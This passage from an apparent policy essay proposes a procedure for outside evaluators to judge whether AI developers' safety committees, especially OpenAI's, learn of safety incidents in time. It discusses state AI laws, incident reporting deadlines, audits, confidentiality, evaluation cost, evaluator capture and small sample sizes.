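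Stelling and colleagues offer the most detailed criteria for governance itself, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The 12 companies lag further behind their best peers in governance than in any other area. The median score was 20 per cent, while a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 75 per cent. Seven of the 12 scored zero for internal audit. An evaluator could use these criteria to decide which duties to look for in the first step, but the scores are based on what a company has written down. The annual report requested from OpenAI in Not For Private Gain would also cover the committee's practice, but OpenAI would write it.

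New laws will supply some of the missing records. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and a company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. A duty to inform the committee would therefore be easier to enforce if the company wrote it into the framework, though Stelling and colleagues add that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. OpenAI published a separate framework for this law in May 2026. Not For Private Gain says it applies largely to models released to outside users, whereas the company's older framework also covers internal use. The difference matters because the July attack came from internal testing.

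SB 53 also gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. As enacted in 2025, the law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so a list based on these reports could leave out most of the incidents an evaluator wants to trace. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to add rules to the law, according to Fortune (2026). New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline and takes effect in 2027. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, and they also agree to report serious incidents.

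These reports come from the companies, and regulators may keep many of them confidential. They would be much more useful for judging boards if the form had one more line for the date someone told the safety committee.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would let AI auditors enrol on a public state register and let people report auditors' misconduct there. Members of Congress have proposed independent security audits of the most powerful models. Whether such audits help outsiders evaluate a safety committee will depend on what they have to cover, since an auditor could test a model or confirm that the committee exists without examining its work.

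OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general already provide a more direct route, because they entitle the attorney general to hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. An evaluator appointed this way would not depend on the company for the job, but the company could still resist requests for its records. In California, an expert the state hires now may look like a witness for one side, because the state is suing both OpenAI's company and the foundation to which the committee belongs. Delaware's attorney general could appoint one instead. California's lawsuit may also lead to the disclosure of the committee's messages without an evaluator.

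### Secrecy, cost, capture and small numbers

Developers worry that evaluators working in their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. This is a serious concern for models and training methods, but tracing an incident mostly requires dates, minutes and messages. The evaluator can read these on the company's devices and black out the technical content. Some information may also need to stay confidential only for a limited time. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) includes an excerpt from the company's past contracts with outside testers in which the duty of confidentiality lasts two years, except for trade secrets.

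The Associated Press's *Who is Zico Kolter?* reported in late 2025 that Kolter, the committee's chair, declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. The following May he told a court that it had formally requested two delays. An evaluator could reasonably ask every year how many delays the committee has requested, because the answer would not reveal how to build a model. A stronger argument for secrecy is that directors may write less in their minutes if they expect outsiders to read them. The evaluator can partly prevent this by agreeing in advance on what each record must contain and treating a missing record as a failure.

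The whole procedure would take a modest amount of work. It would total 120 working days if 20 incidents take three days each, 30 decisions take two reviewers half a day each, 20 interviews take half a day each, and the claims, forecasts and report take another 20 days. By comparison, Apollo's six people will spend about 500 working days at OpenAI over four months. The company's staff would also have to search for records, which could cost the company more than the evaluator's fee. If they have trouble finding out when directors were told about an incident, that would be useful for the company to know.

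Capture is harder to prevent. OpenAI says it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. But, like the consultants whom boards hire, assessors may want to be invited back, and they can't do this work without access. They can also have closer ties to the company. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. This suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it also suggests how much a good relationship with OpenAI might be worth to Goodfire. A regulator could weaken these incentives by choosing the evaluator and requiring the company to give the next evaluator the same access.

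Finally, only six AI developers signed the accord, too few to correlate committees' ratings with outcomes. The procedure therefore counts incidents and decisions within each company. Twenty incidents were enough to reject a claim of 95 per cent in the example above, but they are too few to rank companies, since the difference between a committee that heard of 18 in time and one that heard of 14 could easily be due to chance. If all six companies traced 20 incidents each and 70 per cent reached the committees in time, the interval for the group would narrow to roughly 61 to 77 per cent, provided the incidents were independent. That would give regulators a first estimate of how often these committees hear of incidents in time, and each company a rate to compare with its own.
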